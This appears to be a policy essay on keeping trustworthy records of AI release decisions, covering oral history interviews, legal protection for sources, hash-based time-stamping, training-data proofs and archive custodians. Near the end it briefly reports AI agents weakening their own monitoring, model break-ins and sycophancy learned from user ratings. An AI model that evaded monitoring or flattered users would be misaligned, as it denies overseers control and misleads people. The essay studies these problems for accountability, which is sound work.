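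No equivalent body investigates AI incidents. If Congress created one, it could give the body's conclusions the same protection, which might make engineers more willing to explain what went wrong. The protection should not cover developers' own decision records, though developers would probably ask for that. If it did, a person harmed by a model would lose the best evidence of what the company knew before the release, much as smokers would have if the tobacco companies' memos had been inadmissible.

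A better dividing line is the date of the harm. The law could protect analysis that people write afterwards to learn from the incident, and leave earlier records open to the courts. This would not reassure an executive who is about to overrule a tester, but the tester has less to fear, because a written warning that turned out to be right is good evidence in the tester's favour.

### Records for show

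Organisations sometimes adopt a procedure to look respectable and then carry on as before, a risk that *Who Can Say No?* acknowledges. A company might hear an objection only after it has made up its mind, then record it as if it could have affected the decision. It might also choose an objector it expects to be compliant, or give the role of decider to somebody too junior to refuse.

The paper suggests counting how many decisions changed after a challenge, rather than how many times someone stopped a release, since frequent stops may mean either vigilant supervision or careless work earlier on. A developer that had recorded 200 decisions and changed none would need to explain why. But companies can manipulate this number too, by raising trivial objections and accepting them.

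Ordinary messages from the same weeks would be harder to fake than the formal record. If the record shows that the committee considered an objection on Tuesday, but an executive had told the sales team on Monday that the launch was going ahead, the objection probably made no difference. A rule like the auditors' would preserve those messages, so developers should adopt it together with decision records. Either could mislead on its own, because the formal record leaves out awkward details and the messages seldom show who had the authority to decide.

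### Judging by the outcome

People who know that a decision turned out badly tend to judge it more harshly than people who have only the evidence available at the time. They also give too much weight to the one warning that proved correct and forget how many others proved wrong. OpenAI's judgment of its GPT-4o launch may have been right even on the evidence available that week, but the company reached it with hindsight.

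Decision-makers who expect to be judged by results may also choose whatever is easiest to defend. *Who Can Say No?* gives the example of a surgeon who keeps his death rate low by refusing the sickest patients. It proposes that reviewers instead judge the decision by whether the decision-maker disclosed the evidence, stated the uncertainty, answered warnings in writing and refrained from retaliating against critics. Reviewers applying that standard to the record would defend a reasonable decision that went wrong, and would condemn an unexplained refusal to listen even if no harm followed.

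This is fairer, but a company could pass all four tests and still have poor judgement. NASA's managers wrote a technical rationale for each waiver and signed it, and their standard slipped anyway. Reviewers would also need a way to tell whether the reasons were good.

Drug researchers deal with part of this problem by writing down what will count as success before a trial begins. A developer could do the same with the pass mark for each safety test, so that nobody can lower it after seeing the score. The decider could also record a forecast, such as a 5% chance that the company will have to withdraw the model within a month. An investigator could learn very little from one forecast, but after 50 launches with similar forecasts, they could compare the forecasts with what happened. If the company had withdrawn ten of the models within a month instead of the expected two or three, its deciders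 had been overconfident.

OpenAI never released GPT-6.1 Astra, so nobody can check forecasts of what it would have done in the hands of more than a billion users. People can judge whether the decision not to release it was sound only by looking at the evidence and arguments from September 2026, and most of those are still private.

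## What can interviews add to the documents?

Interviewers can ask about things that nobody wrote down, such as an argument in a corridor or a tester's doubt. Even if OpenAI opened all its files on GPT-6.1 Astra, these would be missing. *What's so Critical About Critical Oral History?* (2024) reports that Dean Rusk, the US secretary of state during the Cuban missile crisis, believed most of the thinking behind decisions is never written down. Oral historians record interviews with people who took part in events and deposit them in an archive for others to use.

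Such interviews can come too late. In November 1962 Niels Bohr, a founder of quantum physics, put off a question about free will and died the next day, as Good (2017) recounts in *Gathering the human stories of science*. By 2017 the history centre of the American Institute of Physics (AIP) had interviewed about 1,500 scientists. NASA's Johnson Space Center started its own programme in 1996 and had interviewed more than 500 people by 2006.

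### From research to deposit

An interviewer starts with the documents. AIP recommends two hours of research for each hour of interview, and Good allows at least 30 hours per interview. NASA's *Johnson Space Center Oral History Project* (2006) describes how staff compile a biographical profile and prepare questions from it. AIP prefers the interviewer to be a historian or a younger scientist rather than a close colleague, because colleagues leave out what they both know. For example, a friend from the same safety team might never ask an engineer what "the bar" was.

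The next step is a preliminary conversation. In AIP's *Preservation Week* (2026), an archivist who interviewed three early-career physicists describes calls of 30 to 45 minutes about the interview's purpose, its risks and the restrictions each physicist could impose. The archivist then sent the physicists sample transcripts and gave them time to decide. Under the Oral History Association's *Principles and Best Practices for Oral History* (2018), interviewees can refuse any question, stop the interview, or withdraw it before the archive releases it.

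The archivist recorded each physicist for about two hours and kept a backup. After an interview, AIP lets interviewees check the transcript and remove passages or place them under embargo. They then sign an agreement that sets the terms of access, and AIP puts the transcript online. NASA's interviewees sign a *Release* that transfers all their rights in the interview to the agency.

Interviewees who review their transcripts can correct misspelt names and misheard terms, but they can also improve their story. NASA's form lets them edit the transcript to "clarify and expand" their original thoughts. An archive meant for accountability should therefore keep the unedited recording, closed to the public if necessary, and mark every later change to the transcript.

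AIP considers an interview unfinished until someone has arranged to preserve the interviewee's papers. At an AI developer, the company usually owns those papers, and an engineer who took copies home might be breaking a contract. The interviewer can still ask which channel the team argued about a decision in and what it called the relevant document, so that an investigator knows what to request.

Journalists usually choose which quotations to print and seldom let a source revise them, whereas an oral historian deposits the whole interview, so later readers can judge the questions as well as the answers. Most US states have laws that protect reporters from some subpoenas, but these generally don't cover academic researchers or apply in federal court, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press.

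Witnesses in court swear an oath, face hostile questions and can go to prison for lying. Oral histories have none of these safeguards, so they are weaker proof of a disputed fact. But lawyers ask only about the case and call only the witnesses they need, while an oral history can cover other subjects and include people an inquiry would rarely call. NASA has interviewed not only Eugene Covert, who sat on the Rogers Commission, but also secretaries, a stenographer, a chief of security and the wives of astronauts.

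### The missile crisis conferences

In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was putting nuclear missiles in Cuba, and the two countries came close to war. Twenty-five years later the psychologist James Blight, working with Janet Lang and David Welch, began bringing the surviving decision-makers together with scholars and declassified documents, a method they called critical oral history. Participants could challenge one another, and anyone could check a claim against the documents.

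*The Cuban Missile Crisis Just Isn't What It Used to Be*, by Thomas Blanton, is the fullest short account. Blanton has a stake in the method's success because he directs the National Security Archive, a private group that supplied many of the documents.

At the first conference, in Florida in March 1987, a former colleague read out a letter from Rusk. It said that on 27 October 1962, the most dangerous day of the crisis, President Kennedy had secretly prepared a fallback in case talks failed. A former United Nations official would ask the secretary-general to propose a public trade of American missiles in Turkey for the Soviet ones in Cuba, and Kennedy could accept. Only Kennedy and Rusk had known about the plan, and Kennedy never used it because the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev backed down the next morning. The transcript of Kennedy's meeting with his advisers that day confirms that he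 was willing to trade, but the evidence for the plan itself is largely Rusk's memory.

Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, described the Cuban missile crisis in his memoir *Thirteen Days*, which Theodore Sorensen edited after Kennedy's death. At a conference in Moscow in January 1989, Anatoly Dobrynin, the former Soviet ambassador, said that Robert Kennedy had explicitly offered him the removal of the missiles in Turkey. Sorensen then admitted cutting a "very explicit" reference to the deal from the book. He might not have admitted this to an interviewer with no other witness present.

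Dobrynin's own report of the offer became public in 1994. A second report, released a year later, describes Robert Kennedy handing back a Soviet letter that mentioned the deal, because its publication could ruin his political career. A historian who found no such letter in American files might have concluded there was no deal.

The biggest surprise came at the January 1992 conference in Havana, when Anatoly Gribkov, a Soviet general who had helped plan the deployment, mentioned that Soviet forces in Cuba had also had tactical nuclear weapons. These are smaller weapons meant for the battlefield. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, thought the translation was wrong, according to UNH Magazine. Some scholars did not believe Gribkov, but documents later showed that there had been more of these weapons than he described.

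Gribkov also maintained that Issa Pliev, the Soviet commander in Cuba, could have used nuclear weapons against an American invasion without asking Moscow. Kramer (1995) disagrees in *The "Lessons" of the Cuban Missile Crisis for Warsaw Pact Nuclear Operations*. Soviet staff drafted an order on 8 September that would have let Pliev do so if he lost contact with Moscow, but the defence minister never signed it. On 22 and 25 October the minister sent cables forbidding any use of the weapons without Moscow's permission. The cables are strong evidence about the crisis itself, but weaker evidence against Gribkov's later claim that Khrushchev had given Pliev permission in person in July, since spoken permission may leave no written record.

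Interviews can also reveal working habits that nobody thought to record. During the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped small explosives to make Soviet submarines surface, and McNamara assured Kennedy that these were only signals. At a 2002 conference, a retired American captain explained that sailors had packed grenades in toilet-paper tubes so that they went off deep down, beside the submarine. A Soviet officer who had been aboard one of the submarines said the explosions felt like sitting in an oil drum while someone hit it with a sledgehammer. Each of the four submarines carried a nuclear torpedo. Historians call such practical know-how tacit knowledge, and in 2008 NASA interviewed former space shuttle staff specifically to capture it.

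### Remembering after the outcome

*What's so Critical About Critical Oral History?* reports that Kramer praised critical oral history as an innovation but objected that participants misremember events and try to shape how others interpret them. Experiments support the first objection. The morning after Challenger broke up, the psychologist Ulric Neisser asked students at Emory University to write down how they had heard the news. About two and a half years later, he and Nicole Harsch questioned 44 of them again. A quarter got every main detail wrong, and people's confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. Seeing their own handwritten accounts did not bring the original memories back.

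Knowing the outcome causes a more specific error. Before President Nixon visited China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked Israeli students to estimate how likely various results were. When the students later tried to recall their estimates, they tended to remember them as higher than they were for events they believed had happened. A tester who was mildly uneasy about GPT-4o in April 2025 might sincerely remember in 2030 being sure it would go wrong. The students had little at stake, but someone whose reputation depends on a launch also has a motive to misremember.

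Documents can correct such errors, but they can also change what a witness thinks. Just before the Moscow conference, files on secret American operations against Cuba became public. McNamara then said that a Cuban leader in 1962 could reasonably have expected an American invasion. His statement is good evidence of what he believed in 1989, but weak evidence of what he believed during the crisis.

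It matters when an interviewer introduces the documents. *What's so Critical About Critical Oral History?* describes interviews with six retired Finnish decision-makers and an American diplomat about peace talks in the 1990s. The interviewees first told their story, and the interviewer then showed them papers they had written at the time and noted how they changed their account. An interviewer could likewise ask a tester what they remember about a model before showing them the assessment they wrote. The archive would then hold the unprompted memory, the document and the tester's explanation of any difference.

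### A promise that Boston College could not keep

In 2001 Boston College began the Belfast Project, which recorded interviews with former members of the Irish Republican Army (IRA) and other armed groups in Northern Ireland. According to *In re* (Lynch, 2012), the first of two appeal rulings on the project, the college's librarian had warned the project's director, Ed Moloney, that the college might have to obey a court order. Moloney's contract required the project to guarantee confidentiality "to the extent American law allows". The forms the interviewees signed omitted those words and promised each of them "the ultimate power of release" until death.

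The project had recorded 41 people by 2006. In 2010 Moloney published a book based on interviews with two who had died. News reports revealed that Dolours Price, a former IRA member, had given an interview and had admitted involvement in the killing of Jean McConville, a Belfast woman abducted in 1972. The British authorities asked for American help, and in 2011 US prosecutors subpoenaed the recordings.

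Moloney and Anthony McIntyre, who had interviewed Price, argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech gave researchers a right to keep their sources confidential. The court rejected this, holding that a promise of secrecy did not let researchers withhold evidence from a criminal investigation, even if interviewees had been told the limits. Chief Judge Sandra Lynch added that the situation was "clearly avoidable". The Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

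Boston College did better in a second appeal, over the other interviews. A lower court had ordered it to hand over 85 of them, but Torruella (2013), in *In re*, held that judges could review such subpoenas, and cut the number to 11. The lower court had included all 42 interviews with one person, although only two were relevant to McConville's death. It had also included an interview that contained nothing relevant and had another person's code on its cover page.

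The false promise also weakened the recordings as evidence. In 2019 a judge in Belfast refused to admit tapes in the trial of Ivor Bell, a former IRA member, partly because the man interviewed had expected them to stay secret until he died and so had been free to lie and settle scores. The jury acquitted Bell.

An honest warning about disclosure might have led to fewer interviews. McIntyre said that neither he nor his interviewees would have taken part if they had expected disclosure, and the librarian doubted that any paramilitary would have. Some AI researchers would also refuse, and the record would lose their accounts, but the alternative is to mislead them about the risk.

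But in 1998 the same appeal court refused to enforce Microsoft's subpoena for two business professors' confidential interviews with staff at its rival Netscape. Lynch treated that case as different because it was a civil dispute between private parties. A civil lawsuit by a state, such as California's against OpenAI, falls somewhere between the two cases, and an interviewer can't predict how a judge would treat it.

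An interviewer can therefore honestly promise an AI researcher that:

- the researcher may skip questions, and may withdraw the interview until a stated date;
- the archive will keep the recording closed to the public for an agreed period;
- the archive will tell the researcher about any subpoena, if the law allows;
- the archive will ask a judge to narrow a demand that is too broad.

The interviewer can't promise to defy a court or guarantee that an employer won't sue. The form the researcher signs and the interviewer's contract should both state these limits. Anyone who may have broken the law should talk to a lawyer before the recording starts. Recording separate incidents in separate sessions would also help, since the judges in the Belfast case released individual interviews rather than everything a person had said.

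### Who has spoken about AI so far

The best-known collection of interviews is *The Scaling Era: An Oral History of AI, 2019–2025*, by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. The interviewees include Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and about a dozen other researchers, engineers and executives, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's review, *Between Hype and History* (2026). The review contrasts the book with a tradition of interviewing people far from power. But according to Docupedia, the oldest American oral history programmes recorded political and economic elites, partly to fill gaps in the files.

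A better objection is that Patel asked mainly about ideas and forecasts. The book is therefore useful to a historian who wants to know what AI's leaders expected before they knew the outcome, but much less useful for finding out who approved a particular release. Executives also have good reason to be careful about what they say in public while their companies compete for customers and investors.

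The University of Edinburgh's *Oral Histories* follows archival practice more closely. Interviewees received an information sheet, signed a consent form and corrected their transcripts. The university conducted seven interviews in 2024, including one with Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. It publishes the transcripts, most with audio. But the project covers the university's own part in the history of AI, much of which predates today's developers by decades.

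Neither collection covers the people from whom we have the least evidence: testers, on-call engineers, security staff, the contractors who build tests and the workers who label training data. Staff at Chinese developers are missing too. Court testimony provides some of the missing evidence, but in *Musk v. Altman* it came mostly from founders and executives.

### Agreements not to talk

Former staff may want to speak but be afraid to. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left over safety concerns, refused to sign. Altman apologised and said OpenAI had never taken anyone's shares back. The company dropped the clause from its standard exit papers and released most former employees from it, but not those whose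 agreements also barred OpenAI from criticising them.

That July, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had contained similar clauses. It told people who had signed them that they were free to say so and to raise concerns about safety. Outsiders can't tell how many such agreements remain in force at AI developers, because the agreements are often confidential.

People released from a promise not to criticise a company are still bound by any promise to keep its secrets. A former OpenAI employee may now be free to call a launch reckless, but not to describe the test results that made it look reckless. Whistleblower laws protect some reports to the authorities, but those authorities don't include a university archive. Many people will therefore give an interviewer their opinions and leave out the facts behind them.

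A developer could remove much of the legal risk of giving an interview with a written waiver. It would let current and former staff discuss named decisions with a named archive, under an agreed embargo, and promise not to sue them for it. The company could ask the archive to keep specific trade secrets closed for longer, but it should not be able to edit the recording. Former employees who hold shares in the company would still have a financial reason to be tactful.

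### Whom to interview, and when

| When | Whom | What to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Within a month of a release or incident | Testers, on-call staff, objectors and whoever decided | What they expected, whom they told, and what they left out of the written record |
| When someone leaves or a team closes | Anyone in those roles, and the team's manager | Where the records are, what the abbreviations mean, and who else knows |
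| Five to ten years later | The same people, together, with the documents and outsiders who were affected | Where their accounts differ, and why |

The first round would capture people's views before later events change them, and the last would let them speak after most have left their jobs. AIP has re-interviewed some physicists after 10 to 20 years. Its archivist warns that people early in their careers have the most to lose by speaking openly.

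The first round need not take much time or money. Twenty interviews of two hours each would take about 600 hours to prepare by Good's standard and 80 to 120 hours to edit by AIP's, which together is roughly a third of one person's working year. Transcription would cost about $8,000, based on AIP's estimate of $200 per recorded hour.

Lawyers are a bigger obstacle, since they will usually tell a company that is being sued to keep its staff quiet. The OpenAI staff who were on call on 27 June 2026 would be especially useful to interview about the Hugging Face break-in, but they are probably among the least free to talk. An interviewer could begin with people outside the company, such as Hugging Face's responders, and ask what they saw and whom at OpenAI they dealt with. The interviewer could also ask testers of an unreleased model what they expect to go wrong, before anyone can know whether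 they are right.

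## How can a later reader know that the record is intact?

A tester's forecast is good evidence only if an investigator can be sure that nobody rewrote it after the launch. Inventors used to protect their notes by filling the numbered, sewn-in pages of a notebook in order and having a notary stamp them regularly, so that tampering would leave traces. But anyone who can edit a digital file can often change its date too. *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) proposed a substitute for the notarized notebook based on cryptographic hashes.

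### Fingerprints and dates

A hash function turns a file into a short number, called the file's hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, always produces a 32-byte hash, whether the file is a one-line message or a two-terabyte checkpoint. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing one letter gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash, so a hash can serve as a file's fingerprint.

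In Haber and Stornetta's scheme for proving a document's date, the owner sends only the document's hash to an outside service. The service adds the date and time, signs the result and returns it as a certificate. Years later, anyone with the document can hash it again and compare the result with the hash in the certificate. Leaving a copy of the document with the service would be the simplest method, but Haber and Stornetta objected that the service could read the document, lose it, or help its owner to lie about the date.

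To make cheating harder, each certificate also includes data from the one before. The service can't easily insert a document dated last March, because the certificates it has already issued since then don't contain the new hash. But Haber and Stornetta conceded that a dishonest service could fabricate a whole chain, and Mike Just's *Some Timestamping Protocol Failures* describes an attack on the scheme by people who collude. It is safer to publish a value that summarises many documents. *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping* (Bayer, Haber and Stornetta, 1992) suggested newspaper advertisements, since libraries keep newspapers in too many places for anyone to alter them all.

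### Eight records, one value

A Merkle tree condenses many hashes into one. Suppose a launch review produces eight records, and record 3 is a tester's warning. The developer hashes each record, giving H1 to H8. It then joins H1 to H2 and hashes the result to get H12, and does the same with the other pairs. It keeps pairing and hashing the results until one hash is left.

| Level of the tree | Values | What changes if someone alters a word in record 3 |
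|---|---|---|
| Single records | H1, H2, H3, H4, H5, H6, H7, H8 | H3 |
| Pairs | H12, H34, H56, H78 | H34 |
| Groups of four | H1234, H5678 | H1234 |
| Top | The published value | The top value |

To prove that record 3 belongs to the tree, the developer supplies the record and three hashes: H4, H12 and H5678. The reader then:

1. hashes record 3 to get H3;
2. joins H3 to H4 and hashes them to get H34;
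3. joins H12 to H34 and hashes them to get H1234;
4. joins H1234 to H5678, hashes them and compares the result with the published value.

The reader does not need to see the other seven records. If someone had changed "failed" to "passed" in record 3, the first step would give a different H3, and the final result would not match.

Doubling the number of records adds only one hash to each proof. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for break-ins by its models. That is fewer than 2²⁹ (about 537 million), so a proof for any one transcript would need at most 29 hashes of 32 bytes, or 928 bytes. The hashes of all the transcripts would take up about 15 gigabytes. If the transcripts came to 96 terabytes, a machine that hashed a gigabyte a second would finish in a little over a day.

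A reader can also check that the developer has only added records to a tree. Suppose Monday's tree held the first four records, so the developer published H1234 that day. After records 5 to 8 arrive on Tuesday, the reader combines H1234 with H5678 and should get Tuesday's top value. A developer that had edited or dropped one of Monday's records could not pass this check. The check would need at most 30 hashes for a tree of 481 million records, by the formula in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling).

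### Publishing without disclosing

The top value reveals nothing useful about the records. A hash of a single short record is riskier, because someone could hash "approved" and "rejected" and see which one matches. The developer can prevent this by adding a long random number to each record before hashing it, and storing the number with the record.

Suppose OpenAI had published a top value every day in September 2026, when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. If a court in 2030 obtained a researcher's memo from that month, it could check that nobody had changed the memo since, and OpenAI's competitors would have learned nothing from the published values. But a daily value could not show whether an objection arrived before or after a meeting on the same day. The makers of an early time-stamping service planned to complete a new tree more than once a minute, according to a message from them quoted by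 May (1994).

Websites already depend on public logs of this kind. A browser checks a site's identity using a certificate issued by a certificate authority, which is a company or non-profit. An authority could once issue a false certificate without others noticing. McPherrin (2025), in *Reflections on a Year of Sunlight*, explains that authorities must now submit their certificates to public logs, and that browsers generally reject certificates without proof of submission. More than a dozen log services were running in 2025, and the designer of a newer kind of log estimated that his log cost about $10,000 a year. Laurie and colleagues note that the same mechanism could log any kind of data.

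Outsiders need to watch the logs because an operator could show different versions to different people. In June 2021 a single bit changed in a log called Yeti 2022, probably through a hardware fault or a cosmic ray. *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK* (Ayer, 2021) describes how a monitoring program detected that the first 65,569,149 entries no longer matched the published value. Ayer traced the error to one entry. The operator could not repair the log and had to stop adding to it.

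Certificate authorities use the logs because browsers would otherwise reject their certificates. AI developers face no such pressure, but a regulator could create some by giving less weight to documents that a developer produces in its own defence without a proof made when the documents were written.

Public logs can close, so a developer should also deposit its top values somewhere more permanent, such as a national library. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certificate authority, announced that it would shut down its older logs on 28 February 2026 (Aas, 2025, *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs*).

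### Renewing old proofs

On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms, so outsiders cannot yet tell which old signatures to doubt. The findings do not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics. If a hash of the record was printed in a newspaper, readers can check the record against it without relying on a signature, though they still rely on the hash function.

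An archive can renew a time-stamp by stamping the record again with a newer method before the old one fails. Haber and Stornetta first proposed stamping only the old certificate. Bayer and colleagues corrected this because, if someone learned to make two files with the same hash, the old certificate would fit a forged file as well as the real one. The archive therefore has to keep the record and stamp it together with its certificate.

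### Proving what a model learned from

A matching hash shows that a dataset has not changed, but not that the developer trained a model on it. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes a way to check this, called proof of training data. The developer gives a verifier its data, its code and the checkpoints it saved during training.

Before training, the developer hashes every item of data and combines the hashes into a number called a seed. The seed fixes the model's starting weights and the order in which it sees the data. Changing one bit of one item would give a completely different order. If the developer later claimed to have used a more respectable dataset, the order produced by that dataset would not fit the model's checkpoints.

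A model does unusually well on text it has just seen, and this advantage gradually fades. Each checkpoint should therefore show the advantage on the data that supposedly came just before it. The verifier tests this on a 1% sample of the data and repeats part of the training where something looks wrong. The tests use about 1.3% as much computation as the original training, not counting any repeated training.

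In experiments on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, the tests exposed a false history that joined two training runs. Secret additions to the data were harder to catch because the verifier cannot test for text it does not know about. Repeating a segment of training revealed even small additions, but only if the verifier chose the right segment. The method therefore cannot yet detect a few copyrighted works or a hidden backdoor.

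It also does not cover reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own attempts, because nobody knows the training data in advance. This is a serious gap for accountability because the user ratings that contributed to GPT-4o's sycophancy and the faulty tasks used to train Claude Mythos 5 were both part of reinforcement learning.

The verifier must also see confidential data and weights. Later work tries to avoid this with zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. *ZKPROV* (2025) links a model's responses to an authorised dataset while keeping the data and weights secret, but it does not prove every step of training. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) applies such proofs to fine-tuning, further training that adapts an existing model. Neither method could show who chose the data or why.

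### Proving that a file still exists

Anthropic has promised to keep the weights of its released models, but outsiders can't check that it does. Cryptographers have a technique for checking this, called proof of retrievability. The developer divides the file into blocks, builds a Merkle tree from them and publishes the top value. Every few months, a checker picks blocks at random, and the developer returns them with the hashes that link them to the published value. If the developer had lost 1% of the blocks, 300 random requests would have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing block. In more elaborate versions, the developer returns a short value computed from the blocks instead of the blocks themselves, so the weights stay private.

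A developer could cheat by registering a file of zeros and keeping that instead of the model. An auditor would need to confirm at registration that the file was the real model, perhaps by running it and comparing its answers with those of the public version. Even then, a successful retention check shows only that the developer had the file that day, so the checks have to be repeated regularly, with a penalty for missing one.

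### False, missing and lost records

A hash can show whether a memo has changed since it was hashed, but not whether the memo is true. Thiokol's fax approving the Challenger launch would have passed every integrity test, because nobody altered it after Kilminster signed it.

Hashes also cannot reveal that someone failed to log an event. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that when a setting stopped the filters from blocking messages, it also stopped the system from logging flagged ones. About 50,000 people generated the chats on platforms with this setting from May 2025 to April 2026. A Merkle tree built from the log of flagged messages would have looked consistent. Someone would have had to check the raw transcripts to find the missing messages.

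A hash cannot restore a lost record. If NASA had hashed the Apollo 11 tapes before erasing them, it could recognise a surviving copy but could not recover the pictures. A hash would still be useful in court if someone outside the developer held the proof, because the developer could not then plausibly deny that a missing record had existed.

Numbering the records makes some omissions visible. If software assigns a number to each test run when it starts, before anyone knows the result, staff cannot later remove a bad run without leaving a gap. A reader would also see a gap if a company timestamped two memos, one for a launch and one against, and later produced only the one that events had supported. Numbering does not help a reader detect conversations that nobody recorded.

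The software must also save what it reports as saved. In *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures*, Ayer counts 23 failures from 2016 to 2025, 16 of which ended a log's useful life. In six cases, the log issued a receipt for a certificate but never included it. Ayer recommends storing the new top value before issuing any receipt. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) examines the same problem for records of AI decisions.

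A hash can only detect damage to a record, but a copy held elsewhere can be used to repair it. According to *Oak 2022* (2022), an incident report on one of Let's Encrypt's logs, staff identified 370 corrupted entries and retrieved the correct data from a copy at Google. An AI developer could give copies of its safety records to an auditor. The copies could be encrypted if necessary, but someone other than the developer would then need to hold a key.

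Inspectors can also pick record numbers at random and ask for the full records. This would expose widespread neglect but would rarely find one missing run among 481 million. They would do better to start with evidence from outside the log, such as a cloud provider's bills or a supplier's list of tests, and check that the log contains every run.

AI agents have sometimes weakened their own monitoring, so developers must keep logs where the agents cannot reach them. *NovaFabric* (2026), a proposal for sealed records of agents' runs, cites a method by Schneier and Kelsey that protects the entries a machine made before an intruder took it over. The machine regularly replaces the secret key that protects its entries and destroys the old one, so the intruder cannot rewrite earlier entries without detection but can still delete them or add false ones. A separate machine that accepts new entries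 but allows no edits would limit the damage, if no agent has the credentials to control it. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) proposes anchoring the audit trail on a public blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers copy.

### Keeping old files readable

Archivists usually keep old files readable by converting them to current formats and carefully logging what they did. Scientific American's *History depends on records that weren't built to last* warns that careless conversion can misrepresent the original. This appears to have happened when the US Justice Department released emails linked to the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein with rendering errors.

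Converting a file to a new format changes its hash, so an archive should keep the original beside the converted copy and record both hashes, the software used and the date. A reader who doubts the converted copy could then check the original against the hash published when the original was new, and repeat the conversion. Since disks fail, the archive should also rehash its files at regular intervals and replace any damaged ones from another copy.

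Documents in cloud services may be harder to preserve than files on a disk. Google Docs, for example, can hold a detailed history of every draft, but archivists may struggle to extract it without the author's password and two-factor authentication. A developer should export such documents, with their histories, before the authors leave and lose their accounts. It should save chat threads as plain text, so that people can read them without the chat company's software.

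## Who should hold the record, and who may read it when?

At the moment, the developer nearly always holds the exported files and decides for itself what to keep. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) studied what large companies do with research records when they have that freedom.

### What companies keep when the choice is theirs

*History of Physicists in Industry* (Anderson and Butler, 2008) covers the research laboratories of 15 American companies, including IBM, Ford and Bell Laboratories. The team interviewed more than 120 scientists, research managers and records staff, according to Physics Today's *Industrial physics practices highlighted* (2008). Federal law required the companies to keep financial records but generally let them decide whether to keep research records. One company's library director explained, "If you want to throw it away, you may".

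Only a third of the respondents were certain that they could recover records more than five years old. At four companies the servers deleted emails after 30 to 90 days, but a scientist at one of them thought the company kept them indefinitely. About half of the respondents still used paper laboratory notebooks, which had once been standard, and only one used an electronic notebook. Of the respondents, 27% did not know what would happen to their records when they left, and 17% expected to take at least some with them.

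Some companies did much better. Ford and 3M checked whether employees followed the record-keeping rules as part of their annual reviews, and all the staff interviewed there said they knew the rules. In 1995, Hewlett-Packard's legal department made it a formal requirement to keep notebooks permanently. Anderson and Butler found that lawyers tended to "plan for the last war", so companies that had suffered in court for lack of documents kept more, while others discarded whatever the business no longer needed.

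Six of the 15 companies had their own archives, and five had given some business records to outside archives, but almost never research records. Company archives mostly served the legal, marketing and public relations departments, and were among the first things companies cut when money was short. Texas Instruments closed its archive after about ten years. Technical libraries were more stable and more likely to keep scientists' papers.

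The interviews ended in 2007. AI developers probably keep code better than these companies kept notebooks, because programmers' tools save old versions automatically, but those tools do not save the reasons for a decision. In *AI can't remember what your company learned the hard way* (Dressel, 2026), the head of a firm that sells archive services argues that company records are still scattered and that departing executives take their knowledge with them. He has a commercial interest in this argument, but AIP had none and found much the same.

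### Five possible custodians

The table gives a rough judgement of who could hold an American developer's records.

| Custodian | Independence | Technical skill | Security | Money | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | None | Best | Strong against outsiders, weak against its own managers | Plenty while business is good | Uncertain after a sale or bankruptcy |
| A regulator | Good, but open to political pressure | Uneven | Good, but a tempting target | Annual budget | A successor usually inherits its files |
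| A national archive | Good, but open to political pressure | Strong on preservation, weak on AI | Good for documents, untested for model weights | Small annual budget | Best |
| A university | Depends on its donors | Strong in research | Usually the weakest | Grants and gifts | Good, though single projects lapse |
| An independent trust | Best, if developers cannot cut its funding | It would have to hire | It would have to build it | Needs an endowment | As long as the endowment lasts |

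Only the developer can easily run its old models and explain its own abbreviations. It also has the most to lose from what the records contain, so it should not hold the only copy.

A regulator can demand records and punish a company that fails to supply them, which no university or trust can do. But governments do not always keep records secure. In 2015 the US government's personnel office disclosed that hackers had copied background-check files on about 21.5 million people.

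National archives have the best chance of lasting a century. Denmark's has a unit for business records, but Anderson and Butler point out that the US National Archives traditionally takes only federal government records, so Congress would probably have to expand its role. The president can also dismiss its head at will, as President Trump did with Colleen Shogan in February 2025.

The tobacco papers in San Francisco show that a university can run a large public archive of company documents, but those papers came from leaks and court orders. Exxon Mobil and Texas Instruments donated their records to universities, along with money to organise them, but left out individual research records. A university that hopes for another grant from an AI developer may not press it for missing files.

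An independent trust would hold copies under a contract that the developer could not change alone. Software companies already use a simpler version, called escrow, in which an outside firm keeps a program's source code and releases it to customers if the supplier goes bankrupt. METR, the non-profit that investigates AI incidents, is an example of a small independent body that can raise money but is still exposed to attack. In August 2026, it announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. That same month, it disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys to public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

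If a trust cost $5 million a year to run and spent 4% of its endowment annually, it would need an endowment of $125 million, less than twice what METR raised in those six months. The $5 million is an assumption, and storing many checkpoints would raise the cost.

No custodian does well on every criterion, so it makes sense to divide the work. The developer would keep the checkpoints and the bulk of the transcripts, because every extra copy gives thieves another target. Within days of a decision, the trust would receive copies of the decision record, the staff messages, the test results and any unredacted report by outside evaluators, along with hashes of everything the developer kept. A regulator would have the right to read all of it and to fine a developer that failed to deposit any required item. After 20 years the trust would pass the documents to a national archive.

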